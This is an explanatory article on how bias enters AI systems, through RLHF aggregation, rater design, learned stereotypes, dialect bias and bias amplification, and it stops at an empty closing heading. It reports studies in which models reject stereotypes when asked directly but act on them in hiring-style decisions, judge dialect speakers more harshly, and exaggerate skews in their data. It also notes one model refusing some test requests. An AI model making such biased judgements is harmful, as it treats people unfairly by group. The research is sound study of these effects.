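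It has been proved that if people always click on the reply that is better for them, comparisons cannot reliably reveal which reply has the higher average benefit. But people sometimes click on the worse reply, and they do so more often when they barely prefer the other one than when they badly need it. These inconsistencies therefore carry information about how strongly people feel.

In the example with the mild majority and the needy minority, suppose that the majority gains 0.1 from A and the minority gains 1 from B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with benefits multiplied by a number β that sets how closely choices track benefits. When β is 1, the majority chooses A only 52% of the time and the minority chooses B 73% of the time, so A wins about 47% of all comparisons and the reward model correctly ranks B first. When β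 is 10, the majority chooses A 73% of the time and the minority nearly always chooses B, so A wins 58% of comparisons and the reward model incorrectly ranks A first.

More decisive raters made the outcome worse because of the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Near the middle the curve is almost straight, so a person who gains twice as much shifts the win rate by about twice as much, and averaging clicks is nearly the same as averaging benefits. Towards the ends it flattens, so someone who already chooses B 99.99% of the time cannot register a greater need by choosing it more often. The whole argument also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake for them. Mistakes due to haste or boredom would not show how much a person stands to gain.

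Gölz and colleagues measured the worst that can happen under this model. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that a method delivers, so a perfect method scores 1. In the example with β = 10, choosing A gives a distortion of 2.5. They found that:

- If each rater makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population.
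- Without the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, RLHF's worst case is at least about β and at most of the order of β².
- With a limit on drift, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β. It can even have no upper limit if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently.
- An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps to about β/2 throughout. It drops the single score and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any rival.

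In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues responded that the exponential loss is not a basic property of RLHF. They attribute it to a mismatch between the replies that raters compare and the replies that the chatbot tended to give before RLHF. In a typical setting, and with a cap on extreme scores, they found a worst-case distortion of roughly β × *B*, where *B* limits how far apart the two sets of replies are (on a logarithmic scale). With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is of the order of β, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor. They conclude in their summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning that RLHF ["does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences"](#).

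 Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch between the replies raters compare and the replies the chatbot writes, and the later paper shows how much of the loss comes from that mismatch. On that analysis, a developer can avoid the worst losses by having raters compare replies that the chatbot tends to write. Some loss remains, and it still grows as raters become more decisive. These losses are worst cases over imaginary populations, so they do not measure how much benefit the users of any particular chatbot lose.

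A high average benefit does not guarantee fair treatment, either. If the minority gained 3 from B instead of 10, the average benefit would be 0.6 for B and 0.8 for A. A method with no distortion would then choose A, and the minority would get nothing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes maximising total benefit subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. To do this, the developer would need to know what each person or group prefers, which anonymous pooled clicks do not show.

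Collecting slightly more information from each rater might partly reveal how strongly people feel. With one comparison per rater, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between two passionate groups, because both produce a 50–50 result. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate the strength of their preference.

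### Are the ratings preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rater's click often does not express a preference, although training on ratings assumes that it does. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer because someone had asked.

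Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. Some express a real preference. Others come from people who have no view, from people who make one up on the spot, influenced by wording or order, or from a badly designed question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they may disagree about a reply without having different values.

Researchers looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency also skewed the ratings in a particular direction, so averaging would not remove it.

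The flipped verdicts show that the result depends heavily on which raters the developer keeps, but they do not show that the new verdicts are better. A smaller panel's verdict can flip by chance, and a filter may remove more people from one group than from another. Consistency is also an imperfect guide, since a rater who misreads the question the same way every time will pass the test. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably sound where one reply is clearly better, but they doubt ratings on questions about values, where groups are most likely to differ.

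Forcing people to choose one best reply can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts about life in Malaysia. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the panel accepted. For instance, a person might reasonably say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, or in 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

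The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies that a majority accepted. The study is good evidence that people often find several answers acceptable, but much weaker evidence that the discarded answers reflect the preferences of particular communities.

### What are raters for?

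Whether a developer should drop an unusual rater depends on why the developer asked that person. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters.

Raters may stand in for a chatbot's designers, judging replies as the designers would if they had the time. The designers can overrule them whenever they like. As an example, Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in which the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". OpenAI chose raters partly by how closely their judgements matched those of its own researchers.

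Raters may instead provide evidence, which gives designers a reason to change their minds when raters disagree with them. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is right, or about what a community believes, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant in this category because Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter raters by agreement.

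Raters may instead have authority, as a small legislature does. Their decision then counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no such authority. A randomly chosen, representative group might, provided the developer agrees to be bound by its decision.

| Role of the raters | Who should rate | How to check the ratings | How to pool them |
|---|---|---|---|
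| Extension of the designer | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | See whether raters agree | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Do not expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
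| Authority | A random, representative group | Do not expect agreement | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority vote |

Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. Designers can reasonably decide whether a chatbot sounds cheerful or formal, but he would give a representative group authority over whether it takes sides in a political controversy. Mixing incompatible roles causes problems. For example, a developer who wants to know what the public finds offensive, but removes raters who disagree with the company, will learn mostly what the company finds offensive. Chua and colleagues cite experiments in which changing raters' demographics changed how the trained model behaved.

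In the Pell Grant case, how a company should use raters depends on their role. If raters are an extension of the designers, a company that wants poorer students to hear about the grant can tell its raters to reward replies that mention it. If they provide evidence about what helps students afford college, the company should ask financial-aid advisers and students who have needed the money. If they have authority, it should select a representative group of students, though most of them may vote to leave the grant out.

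## How do stereotypes in text become a language model's judgements?

Ratings come late in a chatbot's training. By then the underlying language model has learned from text which traits are associated with which groups, because these associations help it predict the next word.

### How prediction produces associations

Suppose the model has to continue the sentence "Julia left work early to plan the". If "wedding" follows women's names more often than men's in the training text, the model will predict that text more accurately by making "wedding" more likely after "Julia" than after "Ben", so training pushes it to do so. This can happen even if every sentence behind the pattern is true and kindly meant, and nobody wrote or believed that weddings matter more to women.

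The same thing happens with words that have nothing to do with people, without any writer intending it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gives the example of "cause", which mostly appears near bad things such as damage and illness, and "restore", which mostly appears near good things such as peace and health. People rate both words as neutral, but on indirect tests they associate words like "cause" with unpleasant things and words like "restore" with pleasant ones.

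Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured learned associations in a 2017 paper in *Science*, years before ChatGPT. They studied word embeddings, an older technique that turns each word into a long list of numbers according to the words it appears near. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists, even if they never share a sentence. The idea of their word-association score is easiest to see with flowers and insects:

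1. Take the name of a flower. Work out its average similarity to a set of pleasant words and subtract its average similarity to a set of unpleasant words.
2. Do the same for every other flower and for every insect.
3. Subtract the insects' average from the flowers' average, and divide by the standard deviation across all the names.

If the flowers averaged 0.06 and the insects −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.07, the score would be about 1.4. A score of 0 would mean no difference, and the maximum is 2.

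The score imitates the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) reports that Caliskan and her co-authors took word lists for ten associations from psychology, mostly from IAT studies, and found all ten associations in the embeddings. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, and European American names more strongly than African American names. Men's names were associated more with careers, and women's names more with family.

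A score like this shows that a model contains a pattern, but not which text the pattern came from or whether any of the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Changing the text changes the model

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, directly tested the influence of the text. They had 56 language models write sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", 2,000 per model, and used another program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Nearly all the models wrote more favourably about "us" than about "them", and most were about as biased as the human-written web text used for comparison.

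The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) three families of models on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.9 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 1.8 times as high after "They are" as after "We are". Fine-tuning raised these ratios to 4.6 and 6.5. One model fine-tuned on Republican tweets completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

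To find out which tweets affected the bias, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, on several selections of them. Leaving out half of the positive sentences about "us", or half of the negative sentences about "them", made little difference. Leaving out all of both kinds returned the bias to roughly its level before fine-tuning, or lower. This is good causal evidence that the text affects the bias, because the researchers changed the tweets and kept the model the same. It also suggests that partly cleaning up the text may do little to reduce bias. But these were small models fine-tuned on a narrow set of political tweets, and the experiment measured the tone of their output towards an unnamed "they", which is quite different from how a chatbot treats a particular group.

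The tweets were often openly hostile. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that models can also pick up a preference from text that does not express one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which trade one for one. In one version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices are not evidence that people preferred Tenits, since anyone would take the larger sum. When the models then chose between a lottery and a sure payment, they took the sure payment more often if it was in Tenits. The effect was about as large as in another version, where people had given up money to get the currency they preferred. In every run, GPT-4o's explanation treated people's choices as evidence that they liked one currency better.

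The models even copied a bias that their source described as a bias. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. With no paper to read, GPT-4o gave losses about 9% more weight. After it read the abstract of a review that had found strong loss aversion in people, the figure was 79%, and after one that had found hardly any, it was 4%. (The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which rather invites copying.)

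These experiments were about money, and the text about the biases was in a prompt, not in the training data. But if training on text about groups has the same effect, a model could learn a stereotype from a scholarly article that documents it. It could also treat the fact that many women have low-paid jobs as a sign that women prefer those jobs.

### Rejecting a stereotype and acting on it

Developers train chatbots not to express stereotypes, and the training works well on direct tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions that the supplied information could not answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough to keep their job. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women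 are bad at managing people. But when asked to divide two workshops between Julia and Ben, one on weddings and one on management, GPT-4 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop.

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people report when asked, from implicit bias, which shows up indirectly, for example in reaction times. For a language model, the two terms describe only how a researcher tests for the bias. Bai and colleagues stress that an indirect test does not show whether a model, or a person, is conscious of anything.

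A plausible explanation for the gap is that raters see only one or two replies at a time. If a reply insults women, a rater will mark it down, and training will make such replies rarer. But if a reply gives Julia the wedding workshop, a rater has nothing to object to, because someone has to run it and Julia may be a good choice. The pattern appears only across hundreds of replies, so ratings do little to change the associations behind the choice. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, the linguist Valentin Hofmann makes the related point that the people who train and test models have apparently been unaware of the subtler racism in them, and so have not spent time looking for it.

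### Testing associations and decisions

Bai and colleagues devised two tests that need only a model's replies, so they also work on commercial models whose internal numbers are secret. In the Word Association Test, the model gets a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group words beside each. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" or "boy" beside 14 school subjects. It gave seven to each. Five of the girl's subjects were arts or humanities, and five of the boy's were sciences. The score adds these two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

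5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A perfect stereotype scores 1, an even split 0, and a perfectly reversed stereotype −1. A single run is weak evidence, because dealing out seven subjects each at random would give a result at least this stereotypical about one time in seven, so the researchers repeated the test many times with different words and phrasings.

The Relative Decision Test measures whether the same associations affect a model's choices about people. For example, the model writes short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommends one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. The score is the share of choices that disadvantage the marginalised group, so an unbiased model would score 0.5.

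The researchers ran both tests on eight models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, and four open models based on Llama. The tests covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Averaged over the models, there was statistically significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes on each test. The bias was not always in the expected direction, since the models leaned in favour of gay people on sexual orientation. The biases were largest for race on both tests.

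The two smallest models, Alpaca-7B and Llama2Chat-7B, had the weakest associations and made some of the least biased decisions. But model size was not generally linked to biased decisions, and the two Claude models made the most biased ones. Overall, decisions were less biased than associations, though the two were related. When GPT-4 took both tests in one prompt, a 1-point higher association score went with 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision.

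GPT-4 showed much more bias when it had to divide science and humanities between a woman and a man than when it answered yes or no about one person at a time. In the yes-or-no format, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. A model can approve of everyone when it answers yes or no, but when it must choose which of two people gets a secretarial job, a slight association can decide the outcome. Employers also make a forced choice when they have two finalists for one vacancy.

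Some of the decisions are unlike real ones, such as which of two preschoolers should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". Bai and colleagues accept that their decision tasks closely mirror the word lists, which probably makes the link between associations and decisions look stronger than it would be in ordinary use.

### When "black" could be a colour

The words "black" and "white", which are also colours, produced the largest racial associations in these tests. African names produced weaker ones. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes a model safe and helpful.

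| What the test counted | Before safety training | After safety training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with statements linking "black" to bad things | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairing "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Safety training reduced explicit bias and increased implicit bias. But when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the safety-trained model made the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned against the stereotype. When the prompt introduced "black" and "white" as colours, the model made the pairing 93.6% of the time. This was almost the same rate as when the prompt didn't say what the words referred to, so the model seemed to be reading "black" as a colour there too.

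To check, the researchers looked inside a smaller version, Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's internal numbers for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing task into a new question, which asked whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the safety-trained model, the copied numbers raised the probability of "colour" relative to "race" as much as numbers from a prompt plainly about colours did. In the model without safety training, they changed the relative probabilities little. Sun and colleagues conclude that the safety-trained model does not represent race in such ambiguous contexts, so its training against racist output probably has no effect there. Editing the model so that it did represent race reduced the bias, which supports their explanation.

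A sceptic could argue that pairing a colour with "guilty" is not racism, because the model has learned how English uses colour words, as in "blackmail" and "blacklist". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. By a stricter standard, the rise to 91.4% is rather weak evidence of how the model treats Black people, and the result for names is reassuring. The objection also weakens the most dramatic of Bai and colleagues' word associations, but it does not apply to the hiring decisions they tested, in which the candidates were clearly people.

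### Judging people by their dialect

A dialect can suggest someone's race without any mention of it, so colour words cannot explain the bias that Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. They found that language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of standard American English. The models were more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs for them, and to suggest that they be convicted of crimes or sentenced to death. When asked openly about African Americans, the models expressed more positive stereotypes. Training on human preferences widened the gap between these open stereotypes and the ones triggered by dialect. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that human monitoring had curbed overt racism in models but had no effect on dialect bias.

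Comparing only these two varieties makes it hard to tell whether a model is reacting to race or to prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Most speakers of both are Black, but the standard variety has more prestige. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 sets of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties. They gave these to ten models with publicly downloadable weights and measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady". The writer might be a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. From more than half a million scores, the researchers found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

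Abdullah says in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that this bias is in the probabilities a model gives to words, so ordinary tests of its finished text will not detect it. But if a landlord's software ranked applicants by the probability of the word "reliable", a small difference in that probability could decide who got the flat.

Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the sentences mean the same thing. This is nearly right, but rewriting a sentence in another dialect can also change its spelling, length and apparent formality. A model might react to those features in anyone's writing, though the applicant would lose the flat whether it reacted to them or to the dialect.

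*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that all the models tested had negative associations with dialect speakers and reproduced them in their decisions. The bias was stronger when the prompt explicitly described people as dialect speakers than when it only showed their writing, which complicates the idea that models show less bias when a prompt names the group. One possible reason is that developers have worked hard on how models write about race and have given much less thought to speakers of German dialects.

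### Does reasoning help?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could help them detect a stereotype. The results of two studies on this seem to conflict.

Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test by telling each model which answers to give. In one condition, for example, the model had to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", and in the other it had to do the reverse. Lee and Lai counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's reasoning as a substitute for reaction time. Four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, used more tokens on the counter-stereotypical pairings in most of the ten tests. For o3-mini, the average difference was 53%. A fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used more tokens on the stereotypical pairings in the race and gender tests. Its reasoning often discussed whether the task was about bias,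 and it refused 21% of the requests, mostly those that told it to use the stereotypical pairings.

Apsel and Jones let the models choose their own answers. They ran the Word Association Test on fifteen stereotypes, with and without reasoning, and compared the average scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
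| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Only the first two reductions were statistically significant. The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, because it uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

Both findings can be true, because one study measured how much work a model did to reach a fixed answer and the other measured which answer it chose. A model may need extra steps to go against an association and still reach a less biased answer. Neither study measured both in the same model, so this explanation is untested.

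In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones repeated their test with words like "cause" and "restore", and reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations in any of the models. Reasoning therefore does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. It may instead help some models apply what developers taught them about stereotypes, which does not cover words like "cause". The extra tokens that Lee and Lai counted also appeared when models had to pair flowers with unpleasant words, so they may have nothing to do with prejudice.

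Among the social stereotypes, those about skin tone and body weight changed least with reasoning. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is because words such as "dark" and "fat" also have ordinary meanings unrelated to people. Sun and colleagues' explanation would also fit, since a model that reads "dark" as describing a room has no stereotype to correct.

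## Why can a model be more biased than the people it learned from?

A model that copied people's judgements exactly would be as biased as they are, but some models show a larger skew than their training data. This is called bias amplification, and one common cause is that the model has to give a single answer.

Suppose that 66% of the cooking photos in a training set show women, and a model has to classify the cook in a new photo as a man or a woman. If the photo is too blurred to tell, the best guess is "woman", which will be right about 66% of the time. The model therefore labels the cook a woman in every blurred photo, turning a 66 to 34 split into 100 to 0 even though nothing went wrong in training. The model's probabilities may be perfectly accurate, because the extra bias appears only when a program turns "66% likely" into one answer.

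### How much a best guess exaggerates

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) calculated the size of this effect for the best possible classifier in a simple case. For example, a computer might score faces on a scale from sad to happy. The scores of the sad faces form one bell curve, and the scores of the happy faces form another that overlaps it and has the same spread. Let *p* be the share of faces in the more common class, and *D* the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations.

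If the classes were equally common, the best cutoff would be halfway between the centres. Otherwise the best classifier gives the commoner class the benefit of the doubt, by moving the cutoff log(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*D* standard deviations towards the rarer class. It then gives the commoner answer in this share of cases:

1 − (1 − *p*)Φ(β + *D*/2) − *p*Φ(β − *D*/2), where β = −log(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*D*

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Subtracting *p* gives the amplification. If 53% of the labels are "sad", the results are:

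| Distance between the classes | Shift of the cutoff | "Sad" answers | Answers that match the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 89% | 53% |

The lean hardly grows when the classes are far apart, but when they are almost indistinguishable, a 3-point lean decides nearly every case. A larger lean can do this even when the classes are easier to tell apart. With a 75% majority and a distance of 0.5, the classifier gives the more common answer 99% of the time. If the labels are split evenly, there is no amplification at any distance. Leino and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern in a real dataset on drug use, where 78% of people belonged to the more common class and a simple classifier put about 90% of people in it.

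This becomes group bias when a person's group is one of the few useful predictors a model has. Suppose that selectors rejected 55% of women and 45% of men, and that nothing else on the application form helps to predict their choices. A model that can infer an applicant's sex from a first name, and must answer yes or no, will match the selectors most often if it rejects every woman and accepts every man, which widens the gap in rejection rates from 10 percentage points to 100. Real forms contain more information, but the same effect applies to every borderline applicant.

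### The part that costs accuracy and the part that doesn't

A developer cannot remove this kind of amplification without lowering accuracy, meaning agreement with the labels, because the classifier already matches as many labels as possible. The loss may be small. In the last row of the table, forcing the classifier to answer "sad" only 53% of the time would lower its accuracy from 53.3% to 52.2%. If the true split is even and the extra 3 points are a bias that people share, some of the lost accuracy came only from copying their mistakes.

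Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that the best classifier would not have. Gradient descent, which trains a model through small repeated adjustments, sets how much weight the model gives each feature of an example. When training data are scarce, it tends to give too much weight to weak features, which barely help to predict the answer. One such feature does little harm, but if 200 point towards one class and 50 towards the other, the excess weights add up and push borderline cases into the first class. This can happen even when the two classes are equally common. In simulations, the effect shrank with more training examples.

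Correcting those weights brings the model closer to the best classifier, so it need not make the model less accurate. Leino and colleagues tested this on a network that predicted whether photos of faces were labelled "attractive". Removing the weak internal features that caused the excess eliminated 95% of the bias in the network's predictions, and across their experiments the method did not reduce accuracy.

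### From people to a model and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to a model and then to other people. They showed 50 people 100 sets of twelve faces, displaying each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" for 53%.

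The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of them sad. It classified 65% as more sad. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network on other labels:

| Training labels | Correct labels | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
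| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

A lean of 50 points means that the network classified every set as sad. Leino and colleagues' formula predicts this for random labels, because they are like two completely overlapping bell curves, where the best guess is always the more common answer. With nearly clean labels, the lean stayed at 3 points, as the formula also predicts.

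The network trained on people's answers leaned further toward "sad" than its accuracy required. It matched 69% of its training labels, and by the formula, the best classifier with that accuracy would answer "sad" about 55% of the time. This comparison is rough because sets of faces may not form neat bell curves, but it suggests that part of the network's 15-point lean came from how it learned, and that a developer might have removed that part without losing accuracy.

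Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. For each of 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They had chosen "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the network. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56% of their first answers on average, and in 61% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had picked up its bias and were not just copying it.

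In a parallel experiment, people replaced the network. A second group studied the first group's answers, then judged new sets and chose "more sad" for 55% of them, not significantly more than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers, and its own rate of "more sad" answers hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

The human partners were less biased than the network, so people had less bias to pick up from them. Two more versions of the experiment help to separate the causes. In one, people worked with the network but believed it was a person. In the other, people saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both groups reached 55% in the last block, so both the network's stronger bias and the label "AI" seem to matter.

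Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six faces, of men and women from three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead did not show this increase.

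These are short laboratory tasks. Few people have to judge twelve faces in half a second, and a recruiter who gets advice from a biased model has more time and more at stake. The researchers did not measure how long the effect lasts. The "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe is plausible, but the main experiment shows only its first round, because no new model learned from the people whom the network had influenced. The influence can also be good. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

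### When amplification happens

The 66% in the cooking example comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), where it was women's share of the cooks in a collection of labelled photos. A model trained on those photos identified the cook as a woman 84% of the time. For "serving", women's share rose from 60% in the photos to 88% in the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and 7 for activities that were already heavily skewed. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so cooking was not typical.

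Zhao and colleagues also devised a correction, which adjusts the answers for a whole batch of photos until the proportions of men and women are close to those in the training data. It cut average amplification by 40% in recognising activities and by 47% in recognising objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it only brings the proportion back towards the 66% in the training data, so any bias already in those photos stays in the model.

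Five years later, in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) looked for the conditions that produce the effect. They created artificial groups by inverting the colours of some images, so they could control exactly how closely group and class were linked. Models did not amplify bias when group and class were unrelated, or when they were completely linked, since the link could not get any stronger. Between these extremes, models consistently exaggerated the link.

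Models with very little or very large capacity amplified bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a model with too little capacity relies on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inverted colours, while a very large one can use group membership as extra evidence to make its answers more confident. Dataset size had the opposite pattern, with less amplification in models trained on very small or very large datasets. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and it was then strong early in training. When the class was easier to recognise, models at first showed less bias than the data. A hiring model is probably prone to amplification, because a first name often reveals an applicant's sex and nothing on the form shows as clearly who will do the job well.

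Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use "bias amplification" for a different problem, a widening gap between groups' error rates. They showed mathematically that when one model serves two groups, its error rates can differ more between the groups than those of two separate models would, even if both groups supply the same amount of data. Stopping training earlier or penalising large weights more strongly can sometimes prevent this, but making the model bigger does not always close the gap.

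### More biased than what?

Measuring amplification requires comparing a model's output with its training data, which outsiders often can't inspect, so many studies of image generators compare the output with employment statistics instead. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Women are 48% of US scientists but were between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the version. They are 82% of social workers but were only 22% of the social workers in one version's images. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) also found that image generators almost always exaggerated the male majority in occupations that have one.

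These results show that the images misrepresent the workforce, which is a problem for someone who uses them in a careers brochure. They do not show that the generator amplified a bias, a point that *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) makes about earlier work of this kind. If a generator's training photos already showed few women scientists, it may only have reproduced that imbalance.

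*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with its training images. The model at first seemed to amplify their gender bias, but many training captions stated the person's gender and the researchers' prompts did not. If people caption photos of women "female mechanic" and photos of men just "mechanic", the word "mechanic" on its own will mostly go with men, even if the collection has plenty of women mechanics. The model did not amplify the bias when its images were compared only with training images whose captions did not mention gender. Amplification was minimal when the researchers used the training captions as prompts. Much of the apparent amplification came from a skew in how people write captions, which the model had learned correctly.

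Roos and colleagues found that the settings used to produce an image could also amplify or reduce bias, even with the trained model unchanged. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and the user can choose how strongly each step follows the prompt and how much fresh noise to add. The researchers had expected stronger guidance from the prompt to favour typical images, and extra noise to allow rarer ones. Their results are a reason to doubt any single figure for how much a generator amplifies bias.

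Thaler and others traced links between gender and occupation from a training corpus into OLMo-7B, a language model whose data are public (cited in Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*). The model's output amplified the biases in the corpus, and later training to follow instructions only partly reduced them.

Gadhia and colleagues studied the newer OLMo 3 and found a skew in the other direction. They asked it for short stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. The model wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest, except in heavily male occupations. Each later stage of training strengthened the tendency, until the odds of a female character were 3.1 times those in the original model. The differences between occupations persisted.

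The examples used in the first of those later stages do not explain the shift. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared in them mainly with men. The researchers had deliberately included some male-dominated occupations that the original model treated as female, which could exaggerate the result. But the original model also overestimated women's share in nearly all of the 84 occupations on the longer list. A skew can therefore grow during training without a matching skew in the examples. Models can also form biases while making repeated decisions.

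Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that AI amplifies human bias and that the problem intensifies with each generation of models. The evidence is more mixed. Amplification is well established in controlled classification tasks, but for image generators much of it depends on the comparison and the settings. Gupta and Brown also found no steady trend, as the share of men in the images rose from 77% to 81% over the first three versions of Stable Diffusion and then fell to 70% in the fourth.

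### When every employer uses the same model

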